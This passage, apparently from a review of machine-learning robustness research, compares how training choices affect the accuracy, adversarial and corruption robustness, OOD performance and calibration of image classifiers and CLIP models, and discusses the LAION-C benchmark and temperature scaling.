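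| Change | Accuracy | Adversarial | Corruption | OOD | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dataset, convolutional networks | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 4.8 → 2.6 |
| Larger dataset, transformers | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 4.6 → 2.7 |
| Adversarial training | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 5.6 → 6.8 |
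| Self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 3.4 → 4.5 |
| Semi-supervised | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 4.8 → 5.9 |
| A1 recipe | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 4.4 → 3.0 |
| Vision-language training | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 4.4 → 33.7 |

More training data comes closest to improving every score, although it made transformers somewhat less robust to adversarial attacks. Every other change improves at least one score and worsens another. Some of the differences are small relative to the variation between networks. The rise from 0.60 to 0.63 with adversarial training is not significant even at Hesse and colleagues' loosest threshold (p < 0.2), although they list OOD robustness among the method's benefits.

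The effect of adversarial training on calibration also depends on which networks are tested. With three pairs of older networks, Hesse and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding that adversarial training improves calibration. The average ECE was 0.09 with adversarial training and 0.27 without it. Across the 11 more varied pairs in the table, calibration was slightly worse with adversarial training.

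The A1 results look wrong. A corruption score of 0.06 means these networks get only about 5% of the corrupted images right, while the ordinary ResNet-50 that Mintun and colleagues tested got 42%. Hesse and colleagues suggest the long training overfits to clean images, but an error in the evaluation seems at least as likely. The networks' adversarial robustness is also doubtful. Under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks than PGD, it rose only from 0.03 to 0.05, while adversarially trained networks scored 0.68, so PGD probably missed harmful changes.

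This affects the correlations because up to 57 of the 326 networks used A1 or one of two shorter versions of it. These networks have high adversarial scores and very low corruption scores, so they lower the correlation between the two. Most of them are probably convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet, the one group with a negative correlation. Hesse and colleagues report that all their significant correlations also hold under AutoAttack, but a rank correlation uses only the order of the networks, and the A1 networks still rank above ordinary ones under AutoAttack. The finding that adversarial and corruption robustness are uncorrelated is therefore less certain than the size of the study suggests.

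To recommend networks, Hesse and colleagues combine the nine qualities into one score:

score = the weighted average, over qualities, of (the network's value − the mean over networks) / the standard deviation over networks

With PGD and the one-step attack, the five best networks all had self-supervised or semi-supervised training. With AutoAttack, all five were adversarially trained. The ranking changed because AutoAttack reduces the adversarial robustness of nearly every ordinary network to almost zero, which leaves a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of only 0.03. A network that scores 0.72 is about 23 standard deviations above the mean. Adversarial robustness has a weight of 1/3 out of a total of 6, so it adds about 1.3 to a final score of 1.45. An engineer who averages conflicting measures has to decide how much each one counts, and here that depended mostly on the choice of attack.

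### Predicting how far accuracy falls

Instead of comparing finished networks from many developers, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained many versions of three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The versions differed in settings such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay, which penalises large weights. The researchers then asked which quantities, calculated from the original data alone, predict a network's accuracy gap:

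accuracy gap = accuracy on the training images − accuracy on the test images

They calculated the gap on clean test images, on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and on CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of slightly perturbed images. They scored each measure by comparing networks that differed in a single setting and counting how often the measure and the gap gave the same order. The score is Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged over all these comparisons.

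Measures of sharpness, meaning how much the loss rises when a network's weights change slightly, ranked networks fairly well on both clean and altered images. Several other kinds of measure, including calibration, were weak on clean images but more useful on corrupted and perturbed ones. For calibration, however, most of the benefit came from one architecture, where its average correlation with the gap on corrupted images was 0.36, compared with 0.04 and 0.09 for the other two.

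On corrupted images, many measures performed at or below chance when ordering networks trained with different learning rates, but were more reliable for networks trained with different weight decay.

Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 groups. They scored each choice by normalised regret, which is 0 for the network with the smallest gap on the altered images and 1 for the one with the largest. The last column shows how often the chosen network was among the best fifth.

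| Selected by | Average regret | In the best fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.13 | 58% |
| Input gradient | 0.14 | 65% |
| Sharpness | 0.14 | 62% |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.18 | 58% |
| Loss on training images | 0.20 | 50% |
| ECE on training images | 0.21 | 42% |
| Random choice | 0.39 | 20% |
| Loss on clean validation images | 0.44 | 23% |

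The input gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the image. It is closely related to adversarial robustness because attacks use this gradient to find harmful changes. Its good result fits Ford and colleagues' finding that networks resistant to small attacks also tend to resist noise.

Ordinary in-distribution validation accuracy comes close to the best measures, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely (0.08 to 0.19 for the first row, 0.11 to 0.26 for validation accuracy), so the study doesn't show that any measure beats it on these tests. ECE did much better than chance, but part of its success came from information already contained in training loss and training error. When the researchers removed that part, ECE's regret rose to 0.31. They had limited this analysis to networks with a very low training loss. They did not set that limit in advance, and some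 comparisons involving calibration reversed without it.

They also warn that a small gap does not mean high accuracy, since a network that makes more mistakes on both sets can still have the smaller gap.

This is less of a problem in the table because the networks had to meet a limit on training loss. A network that gets an image wrong gives the true class a probability of at most one half, which adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the total loss. If the average loss is at most 0.01, at most 0.01/0.69, or 1.4%, of the training images can be wrong. All the eligible networks should therefore have a training accuracy of at least 98.6%, so ranking them by gap is almost the same as ranking them by accuracy on the altered images. Without the limit, training accuracy could vary more, and the two rankings could differ substantially.

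### When the training data already contain the shift

Whether a test set is OOD depends on the training data. Sketches are OOD for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but not necessarily for one trained on images from across the web. OpenAI trained the best-known network of the second kind, CLIP, on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. To classify an image as a cow or a camel, CLIP compares the image's vector with those of the texts "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" and picks the closer one. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled training images for the task.

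Suppose a share α of the training distribution consists of images from the future target. Even if every other image is classified correctly, the error on the target cannot exceed

error on the target ≤ error on the training distribution / α.

If the target makes up 10% of the data and the overall error is 2%, the error on the target is at most 20%. The argument that no test can guarantee anything about an unobserved region doesn't apply here, because the data now include that region. The guarantee is useless for very small shares, although one image in a million is still 2,000 images in a collection of two billion.

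Broader data can also change which measure ranks the right classifier first. Suppose 10% of a web collection of cows and camels came from the swapped future and the rest resembled the pooled photographs. The background classifier B would then be right on 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 84%, of the images, and the shape classifier S on 85%. S would have the higher ordinary accuracy whenever more than about 8.5% of the collection came from the swapped future.

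*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) attributes CLIP's robustness to its diverse training data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that test sets with unusual styles overlap with LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. A high score on sketches may therefore mean only that the model has seen many sketches. We can't tell from the overlap alone how much of the score it explains.

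Hesse and colleagues argue that the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. Vision-language models took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on their OOD datasets. The best reached 87%, compared with 79% for the best network trained on a large dataset without text. Hesse and colleagues suspect the captions help. But large datasets also differ in content, and a web crawl may contain more drawings than a collection of photographs of the same size. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train models with and without text on the same images.

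### A corruption test for web-trained models

The same problem affects corruption tests. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M and easily found images like those in ImageNet-C, with noise, blur, bad weather or compression. They built LAION-C to replace it, using six distortions that they expect to be rare even on the web:

- **mosaic**: small pictures of similar colours replace the tiles of the image;
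- **glitched**: horizontal lines cover shifted strips and displaced colours;
- **vertical lines**: bent line segments make up the whole image;
- **geometric shapes**: overlapping circles, squares and stars cover the image;
- **stickers**: patches of other images hide parts of the object;
- **luminance checkerboard**: neighbouring squares differ sharply in brightness.

LAION-C applies each distortion at five strengths to 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog or boat, for a total of about 131,000 distorted images. Li and colleagues tested 58 models. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, web-trained models stayed accurate at every strength and differed little from one another. On LAION-C, accuracy was lower, fell faster as the distortions got stronger, and varied more between models.

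The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and spreads of image features in two collections, gives better evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. The distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues also treat LAION-C's difficulty as evidence, but it is weak evidence because they adjusted the strongest level until either people or a vision transformer did no better than chance.

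A test could also be hard because the distortions remove the information needed to recognize the object. To check this, they fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 training images with the same distortions. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
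| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Clean | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Most of the distorted images therefore still contain enough information to identify the object. Exposure to a test's distortions can also inflate a robustness score. In this experiment, average accuracy on the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on clean images fell slightly. If web training has a similar effect on ImageNet-C, much of the progress on that benchmark may come from familiarity with its corruptions.

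Web-trained models also do well on LAION-C, so familiarity does not explain all of the progress. In a laboratory test with 19 people and 11,400 answers, the best models clearly beat the best participants on stickers, shapes and luminance. The two were about equal on the other three distortions, though people beat every model when the vertical-line distortion was strongest. People and models often got different images wrong, so the models probably use different features from people, possibly including the background.

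Distortions that are rare on the web are also rare in use. Few cameras produce a mosaic of small pictures, for example. LAION-C's distortions therefore resemble real image damage less than ImageNet-C's do, but they are more likely to be new to the models tested. Its results are better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar inputs than of which model would work best in fog.

### Accuracy, robustness and calibration in CLIP models

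If web training made models better in general, it should improve their accuracy, robustness and calibration together. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, tested this on 83 CLIP models (32 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet) and 127 other ImageNet classifiers.

To measure robustness, they used ImageNet photographs with labels for ten visual factors, such as an unusual pose or colour. They compared each model's accuracy on a factor with the accuracy typical of models with the same overall accuracy, as in effective robustness. CLIP models did better than other models on six factors, including shape, texture and colour. They did worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about the same on backgrounds. The large gains on sketches and renditions therefore don't extend to every kind of shift, and may not extend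 to the one that separates B from S.

CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than the others either. An earlier study had found them well calibrated, but it mainly covered models trained on OpenAI's own data. Models trained on 80 million LAION images were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in calibration. Using one description per class instead of 80 generally lowered accuracy but also lowered calibration error, although the network's weights were the same.

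Temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant called the temperature, changed how the models compared on calibration. Tu and colleagues fitted the temperature on half of the ImageNet validation images. Afterwards, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, on both ordinary and shifted images. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, scaling reduced the calibration error of CLIP models but didn't clearly help the others. Ovadia and colleagues had found that a temperature fitted on in-distribution data becomes less effective as corruption grows stronger, so CLIP models are a partial exception to that result.

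A follow-up paper, *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), extended the test to 35 vision-language models. After temperature scaling, their average ECE fell to 0.05, while that of ImageNet classifiers rose to 0.15. Temperature scaling could increase the error because the test sets included renditions and sketches, for which a temperature chosen on ordinary photographs can be wrong. About 40 to 50 labelled images were enough to fit the temperature for the vision-language models. These images could show classes other than those in the test set. For example, a temperature fitted on CIFAR-10 also reduced calibration error on ImageNet-R.

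The most useful result for model selection is that an engineer could rank these models on unlabelled target images by their average confidence. After temperature scaling on a different dataset, the models' average confidence on renditions and sketches had a rank correlation of over 0.90 with their accuracy on those images. This doesn't contradict Wenzel and colleagues' finding that ECE on ID data fails to predict OOD error, because confidence on target images is a different quantity from calibration error on ID images.

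The method may have succeeded because web data already contain many sketches and renditions. That would make these test sets close to ID for vision-language models, and calibration normally carries over between samples from the same distribution. If so, the method should work less well on images unlike anything on the web, such as those in LAION-C. It could also fail when a spurious feature reverses, as it does for B in the swapped future.

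In Hesse and colleagues' table, vision-language models as published have a calibration error of 33.7, against 4.4 for the matched classifiers. Temperature scaling, which takes a few dozen labelled images, may remove much of that error, so the high error is a poor reason to reject such a model.

### Large language models

Few recent studies appear to measure two or more of these properties on the same large language models, and none seems to match the image studies in scale. The closest evidence comes from models that also accept images. *BRUCE* combines accuracy on degraded pictures and calibration for seven of these models, but some parts of it use few test questions. Li and colleagues tried LAION-C on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two 2024 models since replaced by newer ones, and found that it was difficult for them too. For text alone, Yi and colleagues' experiments with BERT compare accuracy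 before and after adversarial training, and *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* compares performance on different OOD test sets. Neither shows whether calibration or resistance to attacks predicts which language model will best handle a natural shift.

The definitions are also harder to apply to text. Small changes to pixel values almost never turn a picture of a cow into one of a camel, but adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question. An attack on a language model therefore needs a check, beyond the size of the change, that the label still holds. Calibration depends on how confidence is defined, since the percentage a model states in words may differ from the probability it assigns to its answer.

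The largest obstacle is that developers often don't publish their training text, so outsiders cannot tell whether a test is OOD. Web-trained image models have the same problem. Researchers can write new questions after a model's training has ended, which rules out exact copies in the training data. But the model may still have seen thousands of similar questions, so a new test is not necessarily OOD.
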